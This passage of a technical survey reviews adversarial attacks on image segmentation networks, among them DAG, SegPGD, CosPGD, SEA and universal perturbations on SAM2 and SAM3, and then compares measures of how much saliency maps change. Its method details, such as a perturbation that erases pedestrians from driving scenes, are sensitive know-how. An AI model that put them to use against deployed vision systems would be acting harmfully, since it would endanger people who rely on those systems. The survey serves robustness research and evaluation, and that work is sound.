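A target mask can also be the correct mask with something missing. In driving scenes the attacker deletes the pedestrians and fills the gap with the nearest other class. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows that such attacks leave the other classes intact, so the result is a plausible street with nobody on it. Computing a new perturbation for each frame is hard when a camera delivers 20 frames a second, and attackers on moving vehicles would prefer a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works on any image.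 (Printed patches, which need no access to the digital image, are a separate kind of attack.)

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes two such patterns. One forces the same false street scene onto every image, and the other hides pedestrians. On a dataset similar to the one used to compute them, an average of 78% of pixels received their target label under the first pattern. The second hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. The false scene did not carry over to a different network, PSPNet, where the mask's IoU with the target was only 9.5%.

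The target need not be anatomically possible either. In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) made a U-Net-like network segment the heart in chest X-rays as a heart symbol. They placed the symbol at the centre of the real heart, kept the correct outlines of the lungs and collarbones in the target mask, and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD with IoU as the loss. With the perturbation bounded at 2% of the intensity range, about 5 units on the 8-bit scale, the predicted heart overlapped a small symbol with an IoU of 97.8% and a large one with 95.2%, averaged over 20 test images. Both figures were higher than the network's IoU with the real heart on clean images, which was 87.3%.

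Bortsova and colleagues then enlarged and shrank the organs to find the limits of the attack. Enlarging the heart by a factor of 1.8 still gave an IoU of 95.1% with the target, but for the left lung the figure was 78.3%, because the network often did not extend a lung into the dark corners outside the body. When the target shrank a collarbone, the predicted lung tended to close around it, contrary to the target. They infer that the network had learned which textures belong to an organ and which organs touch, but had never really learned the shape of a heart.

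One of their checks matters for saliency maps because it shows that the pixels an attacker changes can be in a different place from the object that changes in the mask. The perturbation did not lie over the heart. Confining it to the part of the image that feeds the heart's logits did not weaken the attack, but confining it to a box around the heart broke up the symbol.

All of these attacks assume white-box access. When Bortsova and colleagues computed the perturbation on a second network with the same architecture and 77 of the same 100 training images, the attack failed. At the 2% bound, the IoU with the small symbol was 36.8%, and the prediction still matched the real heart at 84.0%. Higher noise damaged all the outlines without producing the symbol. They conclude that the risk from targeted attacks is limited when the weights are secret, but they tested only one plain form of PGD and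 acknowledge that more advanced transfer methods might do better. Ozbulak and colleagues mention that their examples transferred to other models but give no figures.

### Weighting the pixels

Dropping fooled pixels altogether has a drawback. If they have no say in the next step, that step may undo the change, and pixels that were wrong become right again. Gu and colleagues therefore keep them in the sum with a weight that changes over time. If $C$ is the set of pixels with correct labels, $W$ the set with wrong ones, $N$ the number of pixels and $L_p$ the cross-entropy at pixel $p$, the loss in SegPGD at step $t$ of $T$ is

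$$L=\frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{p\in C}L_p+\frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{p\in W}L_p, \qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

In a run of 100 steps, the first step considers only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. At step 51, these pixels count three times as much as the misclassified ones, and by the last step the two weights are almost equal. The attack therefore focuses on causing new errors at first and later also works to preserve the errors it has caused. Gu and colleagues regard DAG as the special case $\lambda=0$, apart from minor differences, and report that SegPGD is faster and stronger.

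The weight in SegPGD depends only on whether a label is right or wrong, so it jumps when a label flips. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between a pixel's class probabilities and the correct answer, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$L=\sum_p w_pL_p, \qquad w_p=\frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}.$$

The road pixel with a probability of 0.705 has a weight of 0.94, which falls to 0.01 once the attack has reduced the probability to 0.01. A targeted attack measures similarity to the target class, uses the weight $1-w_p$, and lowers the loss, so the pixels whose predictions are least similar to their target class get the most weight.

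With a perturbation bound of 8/255, 100 attack steps reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU on PASCAL VOC photographs to 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD. In the masks, PGD and SegPGD tended to relabel most of the image as one class that was already present, so the region where that class was correct stayed correct and accounted for the remaining mIoU. CosPGD changed that region as well. This difference has little effect on the score but matters a good deal for explanations, because an object that the attack missed would still have a fairly normal saliency map.

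Croce and colleagues did not reproduce CosPGD's lead over SegPGD. They ran both attacks for 300 steps on six networks at three bounds each, and SegPGD was at least as strong in all 18 cases. At a bound of 12/255, one adversarially trained network had an mIoU of 26.4% under CosPGD and 15.8% under SegPGD. Their test used different networks and a different number of steps from the original, so it doesn't refute the earlier figures, but it shows that a ranking of attacks on two undefended networks is weak evidence of how they rank on others.

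Croce and colleagues propose three losses. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and its gradient vanishes as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so fooled pixels contribute less and less to the gradient without explicit weighting. This would be a poor loss for attacking or training a classifier, where a confidently wrong answer should produce a large gradient. Another is a masked cross-entropy that, like DAG, ignores fooled pixels.

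The third attacks mIoU itself. Benchmarks compute mIoU from counts over all the test images, so an attacker who works on one image at a time can't optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues use an upper bound instead. Removing the false positives from the denominator of IoU can only increase it:

$$\text{IoU}_s\le\frac{TP_s}{N_s},$$

where $N_s$, the sum of true positives and false negatives, is the number of pixels that truly belong to class $s$. Averaged over the classes, the right-hand side is a sum in which each correct pixel of class $s$ counts $1/N_s$, divided by the number of classes. That sum splits into separate terms for each image, so the attacker can lower it image by image by weighting the masked cross-entropy of each pixel by $1/N_s$. (In practice the counts come from the training set.) In the 10×10 example, with 20 car pixels and 80 background pixels, fooling 20 car pixels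 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.5, while fooling 20 background pixels lowers it only to 0.875. An attack on pixel accuracy would treat the two as equal. This balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of the 18 cases.

The attacker's search method matters as well as the loss. Croce and colleagues noticed that runs at a fixed bound $\varepsilon$ sometimes got stuck, so they spend the first 30% of the steps at $2\varepsilon$, the next 30% at $1.5\varepsilon$ and the rest at $\varepsilon$, pulling the perturbation back inside the smaller bound at each change. In almost every test, this did better than using the same number of steps at a constant bound or restarting from random points. The much stronger optimiser may also explain why masked cross-entropy, which ignores fooled pixels, was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of the 18 cases, even though Gu and colleagues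 found that ignoring those pixels works badly.

Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs all three losses and keeps the worst result. The network that scored 15.8% under SegPGD scored 5.5% under SEA.

### Ten attacks on supposedly robust networks

Results from SEA suggested that earlier tests had been too lenient. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) checked this with ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained networks, all at 8/255. They used four attacks from SEA, DAG with two step sizes, two methods that look for the smallest perturbation that fools nearly all pixels, and two attacks of their own called PAdam, which replace PGD's signed step with the Adam optimiser. For each image, they kept the most damaging attack.

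Published training methods that mix adversarial and clean images in equal parts gave no protection. PSPNet trained with one of them, DDC-AT, had a pixel accuracy of 91.4% on clean PASCAL VOC images and 0.00% under the combined attack. Training on adversarial images alone helped, but it made the masks for clean images much worse. The table shows mIoU in per cent for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, averaged over images.

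| Attack | Ordinary training | DDC-AT | PGD training, adversarial images only | SegPGD training, adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| DAG, larger step | 1.04 | 20.80 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| PAdam, cosine loss | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| PAdam, cross-entropy | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss from SEA | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
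| Worst of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

DAG is nearly as effective as the other attacks on the undefended network, but has no effect on the two networks in the right-hand columns. It leaves DDC-AT with 20.80%, while another attack reduces it to 0.64%, so a test with DAG alone would make DDC-AT look moderately robust. No single attack is best against every network. The cosine loss is best against ordinary training, the Jensen–Shannon loss against PGD training, and cross-entropy against SegPGD training. The best attack also varies from image to image, so the combination does better than any one attack.

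Using too few attack steps can make a network seem more robust than it is, just as the choice of attack can. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on Cityscapes with PGD examples and then attacked it with PGD. The network would have seemed fairly robust after 10 steps, with an mIoU of 28.8%, but its mIoU fell to 17.3% after 20 steps, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100.

Even the best networks in the study lost small objects under attack while keeping large ones, a weakness that the standard score does not show. Halmosi and colleagues measured an mIoU of 32.8% under the combined attack for the smaller of two networks that Croce and colleagues had trained, pooling the counts over the dataset as benchmarks do. Averaging over images instead gave 13.2%, compared with 74.1% on clean images. In one pair of photographs, the attack deleted the small birds completely but left much of a large bird in place.

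In an earlier study, *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, two of the same researchers, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), examine a different question, how small a change an attack needs. In one randomly chosen street scene, an undefended PSPNet mislabels 99.18% of the pixels although no colour value has changed by more than 0.28 of an 8-bit unit. They also attack the network's internal features, rather than its output, by turning them towards a random direction. For some networks, combining this with the usual loss did far more damage than either alone.

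### Newer attacks and promptable models

Work in 2026 has continued to refine the choice of pixels. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start from the pixels about which the network is least sure, usually at the edges of objects, and spread inwards. Their attack, EroSeg, includes a correctly labelled pixel only if its highest class probability is below a threshold,

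$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0=0.8,\quad \beta=0.8.$$

EroSeg is based on the idea that a network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, and that this correction fails once the neighbours are wrong. Its confidence threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so within a few steps only the most confident pixels are still above it. Foreground pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. On PASCAL VOC, ten steps brought the mIoU below 3%, and EroSeg outperformed PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every number of steps tested.

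EroSeg is therefore a fast attack on undefended networks, but the evidence that training with it makes networks robust is weaker. DeepLabv3 scored 26.6% on PASCAL VOC under 20 steps of PGD after training with seven-step EroSeg examples, compared with 25.1% after training with PGD. Song and colleagues did not test their trained networks with SEA or with more than 20 steps of PGD, and Gu and colleagues' PSPNet lost most of its apparent robustness between 20 and 100 steps.

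In promptable models such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model returns the mask of the object there instead of giving every pixel a class from a fixed list. SAM's successor, SAM2, extends this to video, and SAM3 also accepts a concept described in words. An attacker can't know the prompt in advance, so the perturbation has to work for many prompts.

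*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents UAP-SAM2, an attack on SAM2 that uses one perturbation for all prompts and frames. It was needed because attacks designed for SAM did not work as well on SAM2. During optimisation, it divides each frame into regions and assigns a random prompt to each region, which keeps the perturbation from depending on any one prompt. The loss favours perturbations that distort the model's features within a frame and make them inconsistent from one frame to the next. UAP-SAM2 clearly outperformed earlier attacks on six datasets.

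*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies a more convenient target in SAM3, the model's decision about whether the requested concept is present in the image at all. This decision controls the masks, so an attacker who flips it no longer has to change the predictions for hundreds of thousands of pixels separately, which was the difficulty that DAG and its successors set out to solve. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) also looks for a single perturbation that works across concept prompts. Attacks on the presence decision change which output is worth explaining, because a gradient map of the summed mask logits could miss them.

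### What a failed attack says about a saliency map

An attack can prove that a network is fragile but not that it is robust, because the mIoU that remains afterward is only an upper limit on what would remain after the strongest possible attack. The experiments above show how far apart the two values can be. Similarly, if a saliency map looks much the same before and after an attack, the similarity score is only an upper limit on the map's adversarial robustness, and a stronger attack may lower it.

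The limit is especially loose for a dense attack because none of the losses in this section contains the map. DAG, SegPGD and CosPGD all search for the perturbation that most damages the labels, and any change in the map is a by-product. A perturbation of the same size aimed at the map could change it far more. A map may also stay the same because the attack failed. DAG did not change the masks of the two most robust networks in the table, so their saliency maps might well have stayed the same too if someone had computed them before and after the attack. A report of a stable map therefore needs to include the mIoU after the attack, the size of the perturbation and the number of steps. For an attack aimed at the map, the equivalent check is to add steps and try other losses until the similarity stops falling.

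The reverse inference is safer. If a weak attack with a small perturbation changes the saliency map while the mask and its logits stay nearly the same, that is enough to show that the map is fragile.

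## Measuring how much an explanation has changed

After an attack, an experimenter has two saliency maps and needs to measure how much they differ. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* that researchers have no agreed standard for this. Even on a single index, the same pair of maps can score 0.0025 or 0.91, depending only on whether the experimenter computes the index once or averages it over small windows.

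### Differences, ranks and positions

Let $g_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ in the first map, $g'_i$ its score in the second, and $n$ the number of pixels. The mean squared error (MSE) and the Pearson correlation are

$$\text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_i (g_i-g'_i)^2, \qquad r=\frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(g'_i-\bar g')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2\,\sum_i (g'_i-\bar g')^2}},$$

where a bar marks the mean of a map. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of scores. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. The centre of mass of a map is the average position of its pixels, weighted by their scores, and the shift is the distance between the two centres.

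The ten-pixel network shows how these measures can give different results. Its vanilla gradient map for pixels 3 to 5 is 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The table compares that map with four others.

| Second map | MSE | Pearson | Spearman | Top-3 | Centre shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value doubled | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 | 0 |
| Moved one pixel to the right | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 2/3 | 1 |
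| Moved two pixels to the right | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Split in two: 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 6.8 | −0.44 | −0.33 | 0/3 | 0 |

Doubling the map and moving it by two pixels give almost the same MSE, although doubling leaves the relative importance of every pixel unchanged. Pearson correlation ignores such changes of scale, but a single extreme value can dominate it. Changing only the score at pixel 10 of the ten-pixel map to 40 lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.15. Spearman correlation falls only to 0.63, because it uses the outlier's rank rather than its value. However, it gives the faintest pixels as much weight as the brightest. In a map where 95% of the pixels are close to zero, reshuffling those pixels lowers the Spearman score considerably without visibly changing the heatmap.

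Top-$k$ intersection has the opposite fault, since it leaves out everything below the cut. It also doesn't account for how far the bright pixels move, so a speckled map whose bright dots all shift by one pixel can score zero. The centre of mass stays the same when changes to the map cancel out, as in the last row of the table. This is a risk in segmentation, where the explained region may include several cars, with a centre on the empty road between them. Faint saliency across the whole map also pulls both centres towards the middle of the image, which makes the shift look smaller.

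### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed for judging distorted photographs. For two maps $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}, \qquad C_1=(0.01R)^2,\quad C_2=(0.03R)^2.$$

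Here $R$ is the range of possible values, 255 for an 8-bit image and 1 for a map scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first factor compares average brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern together. The two constants keep the fraction stable when the means or variances are close to zero. Identical maps score 1, and maps with opposite patterns can score below zero.

Now take two maps in which 2% of the pixels are 1 and the rest 0, with no bright pixel in common. They differ at 4% of the pixels, so the MSE is 0.04, which sounds like close agreement. (A completely blank second map would do even better, at 0.02.) Both means are 0.02, both variances are 0.0196 and the covariance is −0.0004. The brightness factor is 1, and the other factor gives

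$$\frac{2(-0.0004)+0.0009}{0.0196+0.0196+0.0009}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0401}\approx 0.0025.$$

So SSIM computed once over the whole image reports almost no similarity, as it should.

SSIM is usually computed in a small window that slides over the image, though, and the window scores are averaged. A window that is empty in both maps has zero means and zero variances, so only the constants in the formula remain, and they cancel to give a score of 1. Suppose each map measures 100×100 pixels and has a single bright rectangle of 10×20 pixels, with the two rectangles well apart and away from the edges. A 7×7 window has 8,836 positions, and 832 of them touch a rectangle. Those windows score nearly zero, the other 8,004 score 1, and the average is about 0.91. Putting the same rectangles in 200×200 maps raises the average to 0.98.

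If the 200 bright pixels of each map are scattered at random instead, few windows are empty and the average windowed SSIM drops to roughly 0.13, while the MSE stays at 0.04 and the global SSIM at 0.0025. Windowed SSIM therefore depends heavily on how much of the two maps is blank, which matters when interpreting the SSIM scores that Gipiskis and colleagues report after DAG. In a map scaled from 0 to 1, any window whose values vary by much less than 0.03 has nearly the same effect as an empty one.

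### Scaling, signs and thresholds

Processing the maps before the comparison also affects the score. A photograph has a fixed range of values but a gradient map doesn't, so $R$ has to be chosen. If both maps in the 2% example are multiplied by 0.001, as might happen with raw gradients, and $R$ stays at 1, the constants far outweigh the other terms. The global SSIM then rises from 0.0025 to 0.99996, even though the two maps still have no bright pixels in common.

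Dividing each map by its own maximum avoids that problem but lets one outlier shrink every other score. In the example with the outlier of 40, the nine unchanged scores become a tenth of their scaled values in the first map, and the MSE is 0.28. Capping the outlier at 4 before scaling gives 0.10. Both figures are correct, but the larger one mostly measures the outlier's effect on the other pixels. Dividing both maps by a common maximum preserves real changes in strength that separate scaling hides, which matters if the attack has made the logits less sensitive overall.

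If a perturbation reverses the sign of every gradient without changing its size, the Pearson correlation between the original and perturbed maps is −1 with signed values and 1 with absolute values. Which to use depends on whether the direction of each pixel's effect matters. The centre of mass requires absolute values, because positive and negative scores can sum to zero in its denominator.

Thresholds are worse, because the score can depend heavily on which one is chosen. The ten-pixel map and its copy moved by one pixel have an IoU of 0.67 if every pixel above 0.5 counts as salient, 0.5 if the threshold is 2, and 0 if it is 3.5. An IoU reported without its threshold, or without a curve over many thresholds, therefore provides very little information.

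### The largest change within a radius

All of these scores compare two given maps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead defined a number for the neighbourhood of an image. Maximum sensitivity is the greatest distance the map can move when the image moves by at most $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big\|G_A(x+\delta,c)-G_A(x,c)\big\|.$$

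Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a steadier variant of integrated gradients for image classifiers and estimates the maximum from 50 random perturbations of each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The true maximum is at least as large as the largest change among the 50, and it may be far larger, because random directions rarely come close to the worst one.

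Under random noise, the method is on average about 55 times as stable as the next best. An appendix repeats the test with adversarially chosen directions, which is more relevant to attacks, and the method keeps its advantage. Neither test guarantees stability, but randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee, expressed as the percentage of pixels certified.

Halving every score in a map also halves its maximum sensitivity without making the explanation any better, so a comparison between methods needs maps on a common scale. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also reports the local Lipschitz constant, which divides the change in the map by the size of the perturbation, and relative input stability, which uses proportional changes in both. The definition of maximum sensitivity also does not require the prediction to stay the same. Subramaniakuppusamy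 and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, object that existing measures therefore do not distinguish a fragile explanation from a sensitive model. Their benchmark excludes every case in which the perturbation changed the prediction, then reports SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap of the top $k$ pixels separately.

For overlap they use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pixels in both top-$k$ lists by the number in either. Two top-3 lists with two pixels in common score 2/3 by plain intersection and 2/4 by Jaccard, so figures from different papers may not be comparable even when both are described as top-$k$ overlap. For segmentation, their filter would need a limit such as a minimum IoU between the masks.

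### What an unrelated map would score

A similarity of 0.91 means little without knowing what two maps with nothing in common would score. In the example of the two rectangles, such maps also score 0.91. Every reported score therefore needs reference values from the same images, with the same preparation and settings.

The most obvious reference is random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. If the noise changes the map as much as the attack did, the map is unstable, but optimizing the perturbation had no additional effect. The noise should match the perturbation in both the L-infinity and the L2 norm. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation, as Xie and colleagues did to test DAG, preserves both.

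A second comparison is between the original map and the map for another class in the same image. Saliency maps for "car" and "road" often look alike because both follow the edges in the photograph. If their similarity score is 0.9, an attack that leaves the "car" map with a score of 0.9 against the original has changed it as much as switching the class would. Both class maps should explain the same region, because otherwise the score mixes a change of class with a change of location.

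The similarity score can be rescaled so that the map of an unrelated image scores 0 and an identical map scores 1. If attacked maps average 0.93 and maps of unrelated images average 0.91, the rescaled score of the attacked maps is (0.93 − 0.91)/(1 − 0.91), or about 0.22. This suggests that most of the explanation is gone, even though the raw score of 0.93 made it seem to have survived the attack. The map of the unrelated image should explain the same region as the original map, because the region's location alone can determine much of the map, or all of it in the case of the ten-pixel network.

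Methods that use random numbers also need a second run on the unchanged image. SmoothGrad draws fresh noise each time, so two of its maps of the same image never match perfectly. A perturbed map cannot be expected to match the original map more closely than the map from this second run does.

### Three measures on medical images

Repetto and colleagues ran one of the broader comparisons of similarity measures, with ten explanation methods and eight image classifiers on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. All of their results concern classification. Their attack finds the $k$ most important pixels in the original map, then changes the image to lower their average score. A small cross-entropy term discourages label changes, and the attack accepts only images whose label is unchanged. It runs for 100 steps with a perturbation bound of 2/255.

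They score the result by SSIM, by L2 distance and by a measure of their own, Convolution Density Agreement, written $\rho$. It is meant to forgive small displacements. Each map is averaged over 3×3 neighbourhoods and divided by its sum, so that it becomes a distribution $D$ over the pixels, and then

$$\rho=1-\text{JSD}(D_a\,\|\,D_b), \qquad \text{JSD}(D_a\,\|\,D_b)=\tfrac12\sum_i D_{a,i}\log_2\frac{D_{a,i}}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i D_{b,i}\log_2\frac{D_{b,i}}{M_i},$$

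where $M$ is the average of the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In a one-dimensional version that averages over three pixels, the ten-pixel map moved by two pixels has a $\rho$ of 0.68, against a Pearson correlation of 0.12.

The 3×3 average tolerates only small shifts, because it spreads each score by one pixel in every direction. Two bright spots that still don't overlap score 0, whether they are five pixels apart or two hundred. Diffuse maps, by contrast, can score high even when they are unrelated. For two maps of independent random values between 0 and 1, the averaging leaves both nearly flat, and $\rho$ is about 0.99. A high score may therefore mean that both maps highlight the same organ, or only that both are spread over the whole image.

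This may partly explain why the three measures rank the methods differently. The table gives average scores for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on skin images. High $\rho$ and SSIM and low L2 distances mean the maps are similar.

| Method | Disturbance | $\rho$ | SSIM | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Attack | 0.75 | 0.29 | 17.34 |
| SmoothGrad | Attack | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.49 |
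| SmoothGrad | Reduced contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
| SmoothGrad | JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.59 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Attack | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.05 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Reduced contrast | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | JPEG compression | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.88 |

Under attack, the vanilla gradient does better than Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) on $\rho$ and L2 distance but much worse on SSIM. Of the four methods listed for another classifier, ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM++ has the highest $\rho$ and the lowest SSIM. L2 distance also depends on what the maps look like. Moving one of the broad bright areas in a Grad-CAM++ map changes thousands of pixels at once, whereas a map of scattered dots has fewer bright pixels to change. Even an L2 distance of 50 is an MSE of only about 0.05 over 224×224 pixels.

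Repetto and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the kind of robustness one needs, and they consider $\rho$ more informative for images. That is reasonable, but without reference values it is hard to tell whether 0.75 is high for a speckled map. SmoothGrad's scores are also hard to interpret because they are almost the same under every disturbance. The method may resist all of them about equally well, or most of the difference may come from its own random noise.

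The attack minimises the scores of the top pixels, so an attacker who optimised SSIM or $\rho$ directly might push them lower still.

### Stability, robustness and faithfulness

The scores for Grad-CAM++ show why stability should be distinguished from adversarial robustness. Stability is how little an explanation changes under ordinary disturbances such as noise or blur, and adversarial robustness is how little it changes under the worst perturbation of a given size that leaves the output the same. Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad on all three measures when contrast is reduced, but less robust on all three under attack. A hospital that chose between them by testing on low-contrast scans would have picked the one that is easier to manipulate. The comparison is imperfect because the attack used 100 images per method, while the ordinary disturbances used the full test set, including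 images whose predicted class changed. JPEG compression reduced accuracy from 91% to 77%, so some of those maps were for a different diagnosis.

Faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the output depends on, is separate from both stability and robustness. A program that returned the same picture of a circle for every image would be perfectly stable and robust, but useless as an explanation. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, recall an earlier finding that many explanation methods go on highlighting edges even after the network's weights have been gradually randomized. Edges survive noise well, so such a map can have an excellent stability score while depending mostly on the photograph rather than the network. A map can also change a lot and be faithful both before and after the perturbation, if the network relies on different pixels afterwards.

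The usual tests of faithfulness change the image and measure how the output changes. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, and if the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the important pixels back. Gan and colleagues measure stability separately, as the standard deviation of each pixel's score over noisy copies of the image. They also repeat the insertion and deletion tests on noisy images to measure a third property, robust faithfulness. A map can pass the tests on the clean image but fail them on noisy ones because the pixels it highlights matter only for that exact image.

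Gan and colleagues' own method, MeTFA, tests whether each pixel is significantly important. It computes maps for noisy copies of the image and counts how often a pixel's score exceeds a threshold. If the median score were at or below the threshold, each copy would exceed it with a probability of at most one half, and at least nine out of ten copies would do so with a probability of at most 11/1024, or about 1%. A pixel that reaches this count is therefore significantly important at about the 1% level, whatever the distribution of the scores. Gan and colleagues applied the test to grid saliency, which finds the context a segmentation network relies on. The significant regions were far smaller than the original ones and kept over 99% of the faithfulness. The guarantee covers only the kind of noise that was sampled, so it does not extend to a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

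Segmentation has had few tests of this kind. A benchmark published in March 2026 compares four explanation methods on three pretrained networks, DeepLabV3, FCN and the lightweight LRASPP, using photographs from PASCAL VOC and the Semantic Boundaries Dataset (SBD). It applies five ordinary disturbances at a strength of 0.03 and measures stability as the correlation between the maps before and after. On each dataset the average correlation was about 0.98 for one method and about 0.82 for another, but the most stable method was not the most faithful. According to the benchmark paper, judging the maps by eye would have hidden this trade-off.

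They also propose Dual-Evidence Attribution, which combines gradients with the effect of altering whole regions of the image and gives more weight to places where the two agree. It did better on deletion than methods that use gradients alone and remained fairly stable, but it took more computing time. It did less well on insertion, with an average gain on SBD of 0.114 compared with 0.281 for the best of the four methods, because broad maps do well on insertion even when they are unselective. A claim that a map is "faithful" therefore needs to name the test used, as does a claim that two maps are "similar". All five disturbances in the benchmark are ordinary ones, so it measures stability but not adversarial robustness.

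The choice of network mattered as well. The benchmark also scores how strongly each explanation affects the output outside the region it is meant to explain. For one method on PASCAL VOC, this score averaged 0.98 across three networks, but it was about 2.57 for DeepLabV3, 0.27 for FCN and 0.12 for LRASPP. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, argue from experiments with chest X-ray classifiers that a claim about stability is scientifically invalid unless researchers test it with several kinds of explanation or explicitly limit it to one. By this reasoning, a claim about stability is incomplete unless it names both the network and the explanation method.

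## Saliency maps when the attack changes the segmentation

In 2023, Gipiškis and colleagues used a dense attack to change a segmentation network's mask and measured how much the saliency map changed. Gipiškis describes the experiment more fully in his dissertation. The maps from before and after the attack had little in common, with most SSIM scores between 0.1 and 0.3 (identical maps score 1). Because the second map explains a different mask, even a perfect explanation might have changed, so the low scores may not mean that the explanations are fragile.

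### Peaches and drone photographs

The main dataset has 752 images of peaches from CTI FoodTech, which makes fruit-pitting machines. The company's operators marked the stone and the suture line of each peach by hand. Because the aim was to find the cutting line, Gipiškis merged the two into one class and treated everything else as background. He cropped the images, reduced them to 192×192 pixels and trained a U-Net with four encoder levels. Its mean Dice score on the test images was 0.778.

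The other dataset is public and comes from Graz University of Technology. It contains 400 photographs taken by drones, each 6000×4000 pixels and labelled with 20 classes that include people, cars and obstacles. Gipiškis reduced the photographs to 1008×672 pixels to save memory. He used the same kind of U-Net but started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reached a mean Dice score of 0.693.

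The similarity scores come from 25 peach test images. A cutting line's simple shape makes it easier to study one direction at a time. However, the dataset is private, so other researchers cannot repeat the measurements on the same images.

### Sliding the mask

Gipiskis and colleagues took the mask the network predicted for a clean image and shifted it up, down, left and right, one pixel at a time, until it touched the edge of the image. Each position gave a target mask with the same area as the original. In the drone photographs, they filled the gap left by the shifted mask with the most common class in the image. For each target, they ran Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which repeatedly alters the image to push pixels not yet misclassified towards chosen wrong labels. They then compared the attacked image's saliency map with the clean image's.

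DAG ran for 20, 30 or 50 iterations with $\gamma=0.1$, where $\gamma$ is the most that one iteration can change any colour value. The total change to a value therefore cannot exceed 2, 3 or 5. Gipiškis does not give the scale of the pixel values, which determines whether these changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 5 is below the bound of 8 that most work on dense attacks uses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single iteration could change a value by a tenth of the full range, equivalent to about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the perturbation could be plainly visible.

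The peach images have only two classes, so a pixel that leaves one must join the other. Where a pixel's target class is the same as its original class, the gradients of the target and original logits cancel, so DAG does nothing to keep that pixel's label from changing. The mask after the attack can therefore differ from the target mask, and Gipiškis does not report how closely they matched.

### How much the maps changed

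SSIM generally fell as the target moved further from the original mask, more steeply in some directions than in others. Scores were much higher when Gipiškis first reduced each map to two values with a threshold of 100, and he attributes the increase to this step. Areas that are empty in both maps also raise SSIM when it is averaged over small windows, so the higher scores do not mean that the attack left more of the explanation unchanged.

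He shows the effect of direction as a heatmap around the original mask. Light colours to the left of the mask, for example, mean that the saliency map stayed similar when the target moved left. Where horizontal and vertical shifts cover the same pixel, the heatmap shows the average of their scores. These averages do not measure the effect of diagonal shifts, which the experiment did not include.

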